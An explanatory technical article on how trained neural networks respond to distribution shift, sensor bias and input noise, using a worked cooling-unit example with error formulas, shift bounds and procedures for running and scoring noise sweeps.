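# How trained neural networks respond to distribution shift and added noise

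## What does it mean for a trained network to be sensitive to shift or noise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are then fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. Later inputs may differ from the examples. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and later data, while noise is random error in individual inputs. A trained network is sensitive to shift or noise to the extent that its error rises or its output changes when either is present.

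A trained network's weights no longer change, so a rise in error must come from the data. *Enhancing Fault Detection in CO2 Refrigeration Systems* (2025) adds simulated sensor noise only to the test samples. If the model were trained on noisy samples, it would learn from them, and the test would no longer measure how it responds to unfamiliar noise.

A regression network outputs one or more continuous numbers. A factory might use one to predict a machine's power draw from its temperature and speed. One regression task in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) is to forecast a wind turbine's power in kilowatts over the next six hours from the previous 96 hours of readings on 65 channels.

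An autoencoder outputs a copy of its own input. *Learning unbiased features* (2014) describes its two parts, an encoder that maps the data to an internal code and a decoder that maps the code back. The code is too small to hold everything in the input, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data. Plant operators can train an autoencoder on signals from healthy equipment and then flag sensor readings that it copies poorly, since it makes poor copies of readings that break the usual pattern. *Sensor and Component Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Hydraulic Machinery* applies this method to a pressure sensor on a hydraulic test rig. The rig's dataset contained no sensor faults, so the researchers injected artificial ones.

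### Error on familiar data

The usual score for a regression network is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between output and target. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, and with f for the network:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones and stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. The baseline error is the MSE on unshifted, noise-free test data, and later sections compare everything else with it. For example, in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use a small network to predict the cancer death rate in the United States from the calendar year. Its baseline MSE is 10.19. The square root, 3.19 deaths per 100,000 people, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the target. They had only 31 data points and tested the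 network on the same ones they had trained it on, so the error is probably lower than it would be on new data.

When developers have more data, they set some of it aside before training and compute the baseline on that. This held-out test set exposes a network that has merely memorised its training examples. But it is normally a random sample from the same collection as the training set, so the MSE weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in that collection, and inputs that never occur there have no weight. For example, two networks that make the same predictions between 10 and 30 °C but very different ones at 40 °C will get the same score if every test reading is between 10 and 30 °C. The score is therefore a good measure of error on data like the training data but gives little information about error on other data. Windmann and colleagues found that forecasting models with a low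 MSE on clean data can become much less accurate once sensors develop faults.

For an autoencoder, the corresponding measure is reconstruction error, the squared difference between the output and a target. Noise creates two possible targets, the clean value and the noisy input, so the choice needs to be stated. Suppose the actual value is 20, noise turns it into 22, and the autoencoder outputs 20.5. The error is 0.25 against the clean value and 2.25 against the noisy input. A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover the original data from a perturbed copy, so its training uses the clean value. A plant operator has only the recorded value and must compare the output with that.

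### Five ways the data can change

One example will do for all five. A building's cooling unit has an outdoor temperature sensor, and a regression network predicts the unit's power draw from the reading. In the training data the temperature averaged 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The unit drew about 10 kW at 20 °C and 0.4 kW more for each further degree, and the network reproduces that line accurately. (The figures are invented.)

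*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines several of the changes. It covers networks and other models that sort inputs into classes, but the definitions also apply to continuous targets. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each target value occurs, and P(y|x) how often each target value occurs with a given input. P(y|x) is a distribution because the cooling unit will not draw exactly 10 kW every time the temperature is 20 °C. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same description to allow for hidden influences and errors in the targets. Dataset shift is any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of x and y. The term goes back to Quiñonero-Candela's edited volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009).

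**Zero-mean Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each reading, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The distribution's standard deviation is the noise scale σ, usually given in units of the feature's own standard deviation, so σ = 0.2 here means errors of about 1 °C. The noise doesn't change the actual temperature or power draw, but it makes some predictions too high and others too low, typically by 0.4 kW. Over a thousand readings, the errors in recorded temperature average out to roughly 0.03 °C, but individual predictions are no more reliable.

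Random noise does not depend on the network, whereas an adversarial perturbation is found by searching for a small input change that does the most harm. Noise changes the weights when it is added during training, but not when it is added at test time. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) treats training noise as a way to improve the finished network.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation of input to target, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a heat wave raises the average outdoor temperature from 20 to 25 °C, and the cooling unit's average power draw rises from 10 to 12 kW. The network has learned the correct line relating temperature to power draw, so its average output also rises to 12 kW. Covariate shift therefore need not cause errors, but it can at temperatures that were rare or absent in training, such as 38 °C, where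 few or no examples constrained the network's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

**Sensor bias** is a constant error in the recorded input while the true input and the target stay the same. JCGM, the international committee that publishes the official vocabulary of measurement, defines an instrument's bias as the average of its repeated readings minus a reference value. Suppose the outdoor sensor reads 5 °C too high. When the air is at 20 °C, the record shows 25 °C and the network predicts 12 kW, while the unit draws 10 kW. Every prediction is 2 kW too high, which adds about 4 kW² to the MSE.

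The heat wave and the faulty sensor can produce the same column of recorded temperatures, and the network then produces the same outputs. Those outputs are right in one case and wrong in the other, and telling which requires a power meter or a second thermometer. Experimenters have to decide which case they are simulating. Windmann and colleagues alter the recorded inputs and keep the targets fixed, so they are simulating sensor faults. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) show that a network that estimates heart rate from six wearable sensors makes substantial errors after an offset on only one of them.

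Smoothing the signal does not help much either. *Sensor-Informed Probabilistic Bridge Reliability Analysis*, a review of bridge sensors, distinguishes bias from drift, an offset that grows with time, and warns that passive methods suited to random noise cannot remove drift. For the same reason, averaging cannot remove a constant offset.

Sensor bias changes both P(x) and P(y|x) in the recorded data, even though the relation between *actual* temperature and power stays the same. The network receives the *recorded* temperature, and a recorded 25 °C that used to go with 12 kW now goes with 10 kW. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside such combined changes because they considered them too hard to solve. They may well be right in general, but in this case subtracting 5 °C solves the problem once somebody has found the cause. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*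 (2021) identifies a wider class of such cases, called measurement shift. In these cases, a change in the measuring system, such as a different hospital scanner, reduces performance, and restoring the original features is enough to recover it.

**A changed share of target values** is called prior probability shift. P(y) changes, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each target value, stays the same. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) notes that this is also called "label shift" when the targets are categories. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply the term prior probability shift only to problems where the target causes the input. A cooling unit does not cause the outdoor weather, so for this example the temperature sensor is moved to the casing of the unit's motor, which heats up as the motor draws power. A new network is trained to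 infer the power from that heat. In the training data, the motor runs at 5 kW half the time and 15 kW the other half, and a casing temperature of 50 °C is equally likely at both levels. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error at 50 °C is therefore the average, 10 kW. If a busier building later keeps the motor at 15 kW for 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction at 50 °C becomes 13 kW, but the network still outputs 10 kW.

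**A changed relation between input and target**, or concept shift, alters P(y|x) while the inputs look the same. Suppose the sensor is back outdoors, but a refrigerant leak makes the unit draw 2 kW more at every temperature. The readings are accurate and the weather is ordinary, so the network makes the same predictions as it would have before the leak, and they are all 2 kW too low. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank concept shift as the hardest of the main types. Tests that change only a network's inputs cannot reproduce it.

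### What "biased shift" means

The phrase "biased shift" has no standard meaning. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) uses "bias shift" for a change in the link between a superficial cue and the answer. In its training images, for example, the background colour nearly determines the digit, while in an unbiased test set colour and digit are unrelated. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) uses the same term for a measure of change in how often an attribute falls on the positive side of a decision boundary. In *Impact of Biases in Big Data*, Glauner, Valtchev and State (2018) use "bias" for any difference between the training and test distributions.

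"Covariate shift" is also used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote several definitions that require P(y|x) to stay the same and one in which it changes, and *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) applies the term to added noise.

From here on, a biased shift is a change that moves the inputs in a consistent direction and so does not average out over many examples. The heat wave and the miscalibrated sensor are biased shifts, but zero-mean noise is not. Covariate shift here means a biased shift that leaves the true relation between input and target unchanged, which is narrower than the formal definition. For example, Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with two clusters of inputs, centred on −2 and 2, that move to −1 and 1. This falls outside the narrower definition because the clusters move towards each other and, if they are equally large, the overall average stays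 at zero. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) is closer to the meaning used here. It offsets the averages of the test features, and also rescales their spread, while keeping the regression relation fixed.

### Error and prediction volatility

Prediction volatility is how much a network's output changes when its input is perturbed, whether or not the original output was correct. If adding 1 °C to a reading raises the output by 0.4 kW, the volatility for that perturbation is 0.4 kW. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) perturb each input several times, take the root mean square of the differences between the perturbed predictions and the original one, and average the result over all inputs. Levene and Harris define a similar measure, the average of (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + ε))², where ε is the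 added noise. Neither formula uses the true target, so an engineer can compute volatility on unlabeled data.

Error against the truth does need those answers, and it mixes the movement with whatever error was there before:

f(x + ε) − y = [f(x + ε) − f(x)] + [f(x) − y]

Noise can change a network's output and still reduce its error. If the unit draws 10 kW and noise moves the prediction from 12 kW to 11 kW, the output changes by 1 kW and the error falls from 2 kW to 1 kW.

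A network can also be perfectly stable and wrong. One that outputs 10 kW, the training average, for every reading has zero volatility, because neither noise nor a faulty sensor can change its output. But on a 35 °C afternoon, when the unit draws 16 kW, its prediction is 6 kW too low. Brandt and colleagues call a model robust if changes to its input do not move its output beyond a given tolerance, and by that definition alone no network could be more robust than the constant one. They avoid this problem in their scoring by measuring error against the true values and using this kind of constant predictor as the baseline that a useful model has to beat.

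Low volatility is therefore useful only in a network that fits the data, a condition Levene and Harris also set before they measure robustness. Volatility can also be too low. Prakash R and colleagues expect a good model to hold steady under small perturbations and to respond to large changes in inputs that matter; a model that stays flat under both has probably learned too little. The 2 kW rise in the cooling unit's predictions during the heat wave was an appropriate response.

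## Why does error grow when inputs shift or become noisy?

When noise is small, the network's slope and curvature at an input determine how much the noise changes the average error there. The effect of sensor bias also depends on the slope, but the effect of covariate shift does not.

### Slope and curvature

Take a network f with one output, an input x with d features and a target y. The residual r = f(x) − y is the error on the clean input. Now add noise ε, whose d components are independent and each have mean zero and standard deviation σ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point, gives the new output:

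f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·ε + ½ εᵀ(∇²f)ε

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The matrix ∇²f holds the second derivatives, which describe how quickly those slopes change. Subtracting y, squaring, and dropping all terms beyond the second power of the noise leaves

(f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ r² + 2r(∇f·ε) + (∇f·ε)² + r εᵀ(∇²f)ε

The next step is to average over the noise. The term 2r(∇f·ε) disappears because the noise has mean zero. Products of two different noise components also average to zero, while the square of each component averages to σ². The expected squared error is therefore

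E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ r² + σ²(‖∇f‖² + r·tr(∇²f))

Here r² is the squared error before the noise is added. The term ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared slopes, so it is never negative. A steep network turns small input errors into large output errors. The cooling unit's network has a slope of 0.4 kW per degree and no curvature, so noise of 1 °C adds 0.4² = 0.16 kW² to its squared error.

The last term multiplies the residual by tr(∇²f), the sum of the second derivatives for each feature, and this term can be positive or negative. Noise raises the network's average output where the network curves upwards and lowers it where the network curves downwards. If the output was too low and the network curves upwards, noise moves the average prediction towards the target. For f(x) = x² at x = 0 with a target of 1, the residual is −1, the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 2, so the formula gives 1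 − 2σ². Noise of σ = 0.1 therefore reduces the expected squared error from 1 to about 0.98.

Such gains tend to cancel over a whole test set if the network fits well. If a network outputs the average target for each input, its residuals at that input average to zero, so the curvature term does too. Small noise can only raise the MSE of such a network, by σ² times its average squared slope. For a network with several outputs, the squared slopes become the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input.

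The formula fails when the noise is large enough to move inputs to places where the slope is different. In the example f(x) = x², the exact expected error is 1 − 2σ² + 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.5 this is 0.69, while the approximation gives 0.5. At σ = 1 the exact value is 2, while the approximation gives −1, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative.

A similar problem arises in the many networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the formula is exact only while the noise keeps the input within one piece. Take a single unit, f(x) = max(0, x), at x = −0.1 with a target of 0. Its slope there is zero, so the formula predicts no added error at any noise scale. But with σ = 0.5, about 42 per cent of the noisy inputs are above zero,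 and the expected squared error is 0.09. To find the error at larger noise scales, an engineer has to run the network on noisy inputs.

### Training with noise

The same expansion explains the effect of adding noise during training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network trained with new random noise added to each example every time the example is used. On average, this training minimises the ordinary squared error plus σ² times the slope and curvature terms.

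Minimising that sum directly would be risky, because the curvature term has no lower limit. An optimiser could keep reducing the total by bending the network sharply wherever the residual has the opposite sign. Bishop showed that the term drops out at the solution. The ordinary squared error is lowest when the network outputs the average target for each input, and small noise moves this solution only by an amount of order σ². The average residual is therefore also of order σ², and the factor σ² in front makes the whole term of order σ⁴, which is negligible. (His printed formula has an extra factor of one half before the curvature term, but the term vanishes either way.)

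The remaining terms are the ordinary error and a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian. Statisticians call a penalty on the size of a function's derivatives Tikhonov regularisation. The equivalence holds only when the noise is small, there is plenty of data and the network is flexible enough to represent the average target.

Training a network on noisy inputs can increase its error on clean ones. Suppose that y = 2x, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the network is f(x) = wx. If independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ² is added to the inputs, the expected squared error is (w − 2)² + σ²w², which is lowest at w = 2/(1 + σ²). Training with σ = 0.5 therefore gives a weight of 1.6 instead of 2, which reduces the error on noisy inputs from 1.00 to 0.80 but raises the error on clean inputs from 0 to 0.16.

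### Noise averages out and sensor bias does not

The linear term disappeared from the expansion because noise has mean zero. A sensor bias b is the same in every reading, so its linear term stays. In a linear network with weights w, the bias moves every output by b·w, and the squared error becomes

(r + b·w)² = r² + 2r(b·w) + (b·w)²

If the fit is exact without the bias, r is zero and the bias adds (b·w)² to the squared error. If the network already predicts too low, a bias that raises its predictions can reduce the error.

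Suppose that f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ fits the true relation exactly. Independent noise of σ = 0.1 on each input adds 0.1² × (3² + 4²) = 0.25 to the expected squared error. A bias of 0.1 on both inputs adds (0.3 + 0.4)² = 0.49. If an engineer takes 100 readings of the same state, with fresh noise in each, and averages the predictions, the error from noise falls to 0.0025, but the error from bias is still 0.49.

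Averaging predictions over many noisy readings removes less of the noise's effect when the network's output is a curved function of its input. The average settles at about f(x) + ½σ²tr(∇²f), where f(x) is the prediction for the clean input and σ² is the noise variance, and taking more readings does not remove the second term.

The direction of a bias also matters, because the inputs' contributions are added before they are squared and can cancel. In the example, offsets of 0.1 and −0.1 add only (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01 to the squared error, and offsets of 0.04 and −0.03 add nothing. Contributions from noise can't cancel this way because each is squared before they are added. But when the contributions from bias all have the same sign, bias can add far more error than noise. In a linear network with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1, noise of 0.1 on every input adds 1 to the expected squared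 error, while a bias of 0.1 on every input adds 100.

### Why classifiers tolerate random noise

The 100-input example also helps explain the well-known result that classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into classes, can withstand much larger random noise than adversarial perturbations. A classifier's answer changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, the surface that separates two classes. If the boundary is flat and an input lies at distance D from it, an adversarial perturbation, chosen to do the most harm, moves the input straight towards the boundary and needs a length of only D. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length is perpendicular to it. Random noise therefore needs a length of roughly √d × D to change the answer.

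*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves this for linear classifiers and noise in a uniformly random direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for Gaussian noise when the classifier's weights are also random. For images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, √d is about 400.

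They also studied partly random perturbations, where an attacker searches for the most harmful perturbation but may use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. The theory predicts that its length must be about √(d/m) × D, where D is the length of the worst-case perturbation. They tested this on four image networks with 1,000 images each, and the average lengths were within about 10 per cent of the prediction even when m was as low as 1 per cent of d. At 1 per cent, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long as the worst-case one. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to noise with a small harmful component.

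The flat-boundary condition seems to hold near typical images. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of adversarial robustness, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that the boundary looks far away along most random directions and that only noise with very large variance changes the predictions of most networks in use.

A regression network doesn't have this tolerance because it has no decision boundary, so its output moves whenever the noise has a component along the gradient. Random noise still moves the output less than a worst-case perturbation of the same length, by a factor of about √d in a linear network. The bias in the 100-input example was a worst-case perturbation because it pointed in the same direction as the weights. It moved the output by 10, whereas noise of the same length typically moved it by 1.

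### A network can resist noise and fail under shift

Noise and sensor bias alter the network's inputs, and the network's slope determines how much its output changes in response. Under covariate shift, error depends instead on the size of the residuals at the inputs that have become common, which is hard to predict from the slope.

Suppose the true relation is y = x² and a developer fits a straight line to inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The relation is symmetric about zero, so the best slope is 0, and the best constant is the average of x², which is 1. The fitted line therefore outputs 1 for every input, so adding noise to the input doesn't change its baseline mean squared error of 2.

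Now move the inputs to N(δ, 1), where δ is the shift in the mean in units of the standard deviation. The average of x² becomes δ² + 1 and the average of x⁴ becomes δ⁴ + 6δ² + 3, so the expected squared error is

E[(x² − 1)²] = (δ⁴ + 6δ² + 3) − 2(δ² + 1) + 1 = δ⁴ + 4δ² + 2

The error is 2 with no shift, 7 at δ = 1 and 34 at δ = 2.

If the true relationship is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and a linear model has learned it exactly, its error stays zero wherever the inputs shift, but adding independent noise with variance σ² to each input raises its expected squared error by 25σ². A test that only added noise would therefore make the correct model look fragile and the constant line look perfectly stable.

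Training on noisy inputs can make a network less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to shift. The network with the reduced weight of 1.6 has an error of 0.16(1 + δ²) on clean inputs from N(δ, 1). At δ = 2 this error is 0.80, while the network with the correct weight of 2 still makes no error. Linear denoisers also shrink their inputs and have the same weakness.

### A limit on the damage from covariate shift

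Covariate shift can change the error only by a limited amount if the loss does not vary too steeply with the input. The loss is the squared error at input x, (f(x) − y(x))², where y(x) is the true relation. It is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by one unit never changes the loss by more than L. The size of the shift is the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance the old inputs must move to match the new distribution. If the whole distribution moves by δ without changing shape, W is |δ|.

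To derive the limit, pair each old input with the new position it moves to. The loss at the two positions differs by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs gives

|error after shift − error before shift| ≤ L × W

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how far a model trained in one environment falls short of the best possible model in another. The bound includes L × W plus the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments and a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The paper also constructs an example in which the shift raises the loss by as much as the L × W term allows, so no smaller term could hold in every case.

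In most cases, though, the limit is far above the real change. L is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the input range, even if few inputs ever go there. For the constant line fitted to y = x², the loss is (x² − 1)², whose slope reaches 480 at x = 5. Over the range from −5 to 5, which contains almost all the inputs, the limit for a shift of δ = 1 is about 480. The error actually rises by 5. (Without some restriction on the range there is no finite L at all, because this slope keeps growing.)

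The limit also covers the most harmful shift of a given size. A lemma in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) shows that a shift within a given distance can add at most L times that distance to the error. The worst shift adds exactly this much under certain conditions, for example if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from the data. A heat wave is unlikely to be the worst possible shift for a particular network, so it will probably add less error than the limit allows.

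In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) bound the error after a shift by the sum of three parts that can be estimated from data. These are the error before the shift, a term for the movement of the inputs, and a term for the difference in targets. The target term compares each old input's target with that of the new input paired with it, so it can be positive even when the true relation between inputs and targets stays the same.

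The cooling unit shows how much slack this can add. Its network is exactly right, so its absolute error is zero before and after a heat wave that raises the average temperature by 5 °C. The input term is 0.4 × 5 = 2 kW. The target term is also 2 kW, because the unit draws 2 kW more at each new temperature than at the old temperature paired with it. The bound therefore allows an error of 4 kW, although the actual error is zero.

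W is also hard to estimate with many features. Two samples from the same distribution can look far apart, because points in a high-dimensional space are rarely close together. Chen and Xia note that this excess distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving it would take about a million times as much data. They correct for it by splitting each sample in two and subtracting the apparent distance between the halves. The corrected estimate stayed accurate in simulations with 70 dimensions.

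Their main experiment is evidence that such a bound can sometimes be close. Using data on mutated enzymes from 180 families, they trained a small regression network on the largest family to predict an enzyme's transition temperature, then tested it on the other 179. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely across families and was usually only a little above it. But the calculation used measured targets from every new family, and anyone who has those can compute the error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for dividing the error between changed inputs and changed targets than for predicting error on unlabeled data.

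The simple limit L × W does not cover sensor bias, because bias changes the relation between recorded input and target. The cooling unit's exact network has zero squared error at every temperature, so L is zero and the limit on the change in MSE is also zero, but a faulty sensor still raises the MSE.

### Output sensitivity and test error

A network's response to noise can also indicate its error on clean data. In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) add Gaussian noise to each input and measure the variance of the resulting change in output. They average this variance over the outputs and over networks trained from different random starting weights. The result, output sensitivity, is a form of prediction volatility.

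Image classifiers of several types and many sizes were trained on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Across these networks, the logarithm of sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of test loss. Methods for improving performance on new data, such as batch normalisation and dropout, reduced both sensitivity and test loss. In a regression task that predicted Boston house prices from 14 features, the correlation was 0.77.

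The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how useful the measure would be for choosing between good networks. The networks in that comparison had sensitivities that differed by many orders of magnitude, partly because some began training from very large random weights. In another comparison, of four standard image networks with accuracies of up to 87 per cent, the correlation was 0.65. That was still higher than the 0.41 for the size of the Jacobian, which took more than ten times as long to compute.

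Forouzesh and colleagues explain the link between output sensitivity and test error by dividing the error into bias, variance and noise in the targets. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many networks trained from different starting points, and variance is how much those networks disagree. Under strong assumptions about the weights and inputs, variance is roughly proportional to output sensitivity. The researchers treat bias as negligible if the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, and sensitivity then tracks the test error.

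The constant line fitted to y = x² shows why that condition matters. The line has zero sensitivity, but its error is 2, entirely from bias. The researchers found a poor match when training data were scarce, and they warn that sensitivity cannot account for randomly wrong labels. They do not claim that lower sensitivity causes lower error. Their test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the correlations give no evidence about error under covariate shift.

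## How is a noise sweep run and scored?

A noise sweep tests one trained network on the same examples at a series of noise scales. The result is usually a robustness curve, a plot of error against σ. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the network's weights and the constants it uses to prepare its inputs.
2. Find each feature's standard deviation in the training data. Noise of scale σ on that feature has a standard deviation of σ times this value.
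3. Choose a grid of σ values, starting at zero.
4. At each σ, draw fresh noise for every test example, and repeat the draw many times.
5. Add the noise, then clip or round any value that a real input could not have.
6. Run the network and score its outputs, either against the true targets to measure error or against its clean outputs to measure prediction volatility.
7. Report the average score at each σ and its spread, both between noise draws and between networks trained from different random seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In training it sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.)

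### Fixing the network and scaling the noise

A network's behaviour can change during a sweep even if its weights are fixed. Many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. If dropout stays on during the test, the outputs vary even when σ is zero. Many networks also standardise their inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and both constants have to come from the training data. With noise of σ = 1, a feature's standard deviation is √2 times its clean value. Recalculating it from the noisy inputs would shrink the signal and the noise by 29 per cent, so the test would no longer be of the original network.

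The noise a network was trained on also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted test photographs. They discourage researchers from training on its corruptions and ask those who do to say so clearly. Some of the networks in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) were trained on Gaussian noise at the same scales as ImageNet-C, so the paper also reports their ImageNet-C scores with the noise images excluded.

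Scaling the noise to each feature's standard deviation lets a single σ apply to features with different units. At σ = 0.1, the cooling unit's temperature reading gets noise of 0.5 °C, and a humidity reading with a standard deviation of 15 points would get 1.5 points. But a thermometer's accuracy doesn't depend on how much the temperature varies. A typical error of 0.5 °C corresponds to σ = 0.1 outdoors, where the standard deviation is 5 °C, and to σ = 0.5 in a cold store, where it is 1 °C. An engineer therefore has to convert σ back into degrees to apply the sweep's results to a real thermometer.

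For images, the choice of scale also determines which pixels get noise. Levene and Harris scale the noise to each pixel's own standard deviation, so a pixel that is black in every image gets none. ImageNet-C adds noise of the same size to every pixel, including those in the background.

### Choosing the noise scales

The older convention for images is to test each kind of corruption at five severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this on the ImageNet validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. For Gaussian noise, the levels are standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

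The same severity level can mean different amounts of noise in different benchmarks, so it is hard to interpret without its σ. In the version of ImageNet-C for CIFAR-10's small images, the σ of Gaussian noise runs only from 0.04 to 0.10, so the strongest level is weaker than ImageNet-C's second level. Researchers also disagree about how strong the noise should get. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the noise often hides the object, while *ConwayNet* (2026) adds four stronger levels, up to a σ of 1.20.

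The highest noise level in the grid can change the conclusion of a sweep. *ConwayNet* compares image classifiers with and without a rule, inspired by Conway's Game of Life, in which the activity around a unit helps determine whether it stays active. For a small network that read handwritten characters, the rule made no clear difference to accuracy over the five standard noise levels (an average change of +0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to +1.0), but it caused a small loss over all nine levels (−1.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to −0.5).

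The sweep needs closely spaced points at low noise scales because some networks' errors double at scales below 0.1. A grid that jumped from 0 to 0.25 would show that the error had more than doubled, but not the scale at which it doubled.

### Clipping and rounding

Adding noise can produce impossible inputs, such as a pixel darker than black. *ConwayNet* clips noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1, then rounds each one down to one of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

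Clipping makes the test more realistic, but the noise no longer has a mean of zero. If a pixel is black, clipping removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the pixel becomes brighter by about 0.4σ on average. At the fifth level of ImageNet-C, this is 0.15 of the full range. White pixels become darker by the same amount. The image therefore loses contrast as well as gaining noise, and the loss of contrast causes part of the damage.

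Rounding, by contrast, can remove small amounts of noise from whole-number features. Suppose a count of late payments has a standard deviation of 2. At σ = 0.05, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but rounding restores the original count unless the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. That takes a draw more than five standard deviations from zero, so the feature almost never changes. Prakash R and colleagues add more noise to such features to compensate, so their stated noise scale doesn't describe every feature.

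The results of a sweep also depend on the kind of noise. In shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, the variance grows with brightness and black pixels stay black. On four sets of grey images, the Game of Life rule changed the accuracy of a small convolutional network under shot noise by between −1.3 and +8.6 points. Under Gaussian noise, which also speckles the black background, it raised accuracy by at least 19 points on every set. A sweep with Gaussian noise alone would poorly predict the results for a camera whose main problem is shot noise.

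### How many draws, and how many networks?

The score from a single draw of noise depends partly on chance. For the cooling unit, whose network is exact on clean inputs, noise of 1 °C gives an expected MSE of 0.16 kW². On a test set of 100 readings, the MSE from one draw typically differs from the expected value by about 0.023, or 14 per cent. Averaging over 100 draws reduces the typical difference to 0.0023.

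More noise draws do not reduce uncertainty from the choice of test examples or from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that changing only the training seed can produce networks with substantially different scores on corrupted images, because training on the ordinary prediction task does little to favor one of these networks over another.

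*ConwayNet* measures all of these sources of uncertainty. It trains five pairs of networks, one in each pair with the rule and one without, and tests them all on identical noisy images so that neither network in a pair gets easier noise. On CIFAR-10 the rule raised accuracy under noise by 6.3 points on average, with gains in individual pairs ranging from 3.1 to 8.9. The 95 per cent interval was 3.4 to 9.3 points when it allowed for differences between pairs and 5.9 to 6.8 when it allowed only for the choice of test images. The researchers then redrew the noise in this comparison and three others, and the gain typically moved by only 0.09 to 0.26 points over the standard levels. Training more networks would therefore have improved the estimate's precision much more than drawing more noise.

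Engineers often have only one trained network, the one they plan to use. They can measure how it responds to noise without training more networks from other seeds, but they need those networks to claim that its design or training method is more robust than another. In a simulation based on medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed for such a claim.

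### Scores that divide by a reference

Absolute errors are hard to compare across tests, so researchers often divide them by a reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates at the five severity levels of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

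Averaged over the 15 corruptions, this score was 77 per cent for ResNet-50, a later and deeper network. On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent against 43.5. Its advantage was therefore smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones, so the score of 77 per cent does not by itself show a gain in robustness.

Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, which measures only the increase in errors by subtracting each network's clean error rate before dividing. By that score, networks had not really improved from AlexNet to ResNet. The second score is better for studying what noise does to a network, but the first is still useful to an engineer choosing a classifier for noisy images, who cares about the total number of errors.

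Researchers also measure a classifier's prediction volatility, which is the share of noisy images whose predicted class differs from that of the clean original. For continuous outputs, they need to measure the distance between the noisy and clean predictions instead.

### Volatility under small perturbations

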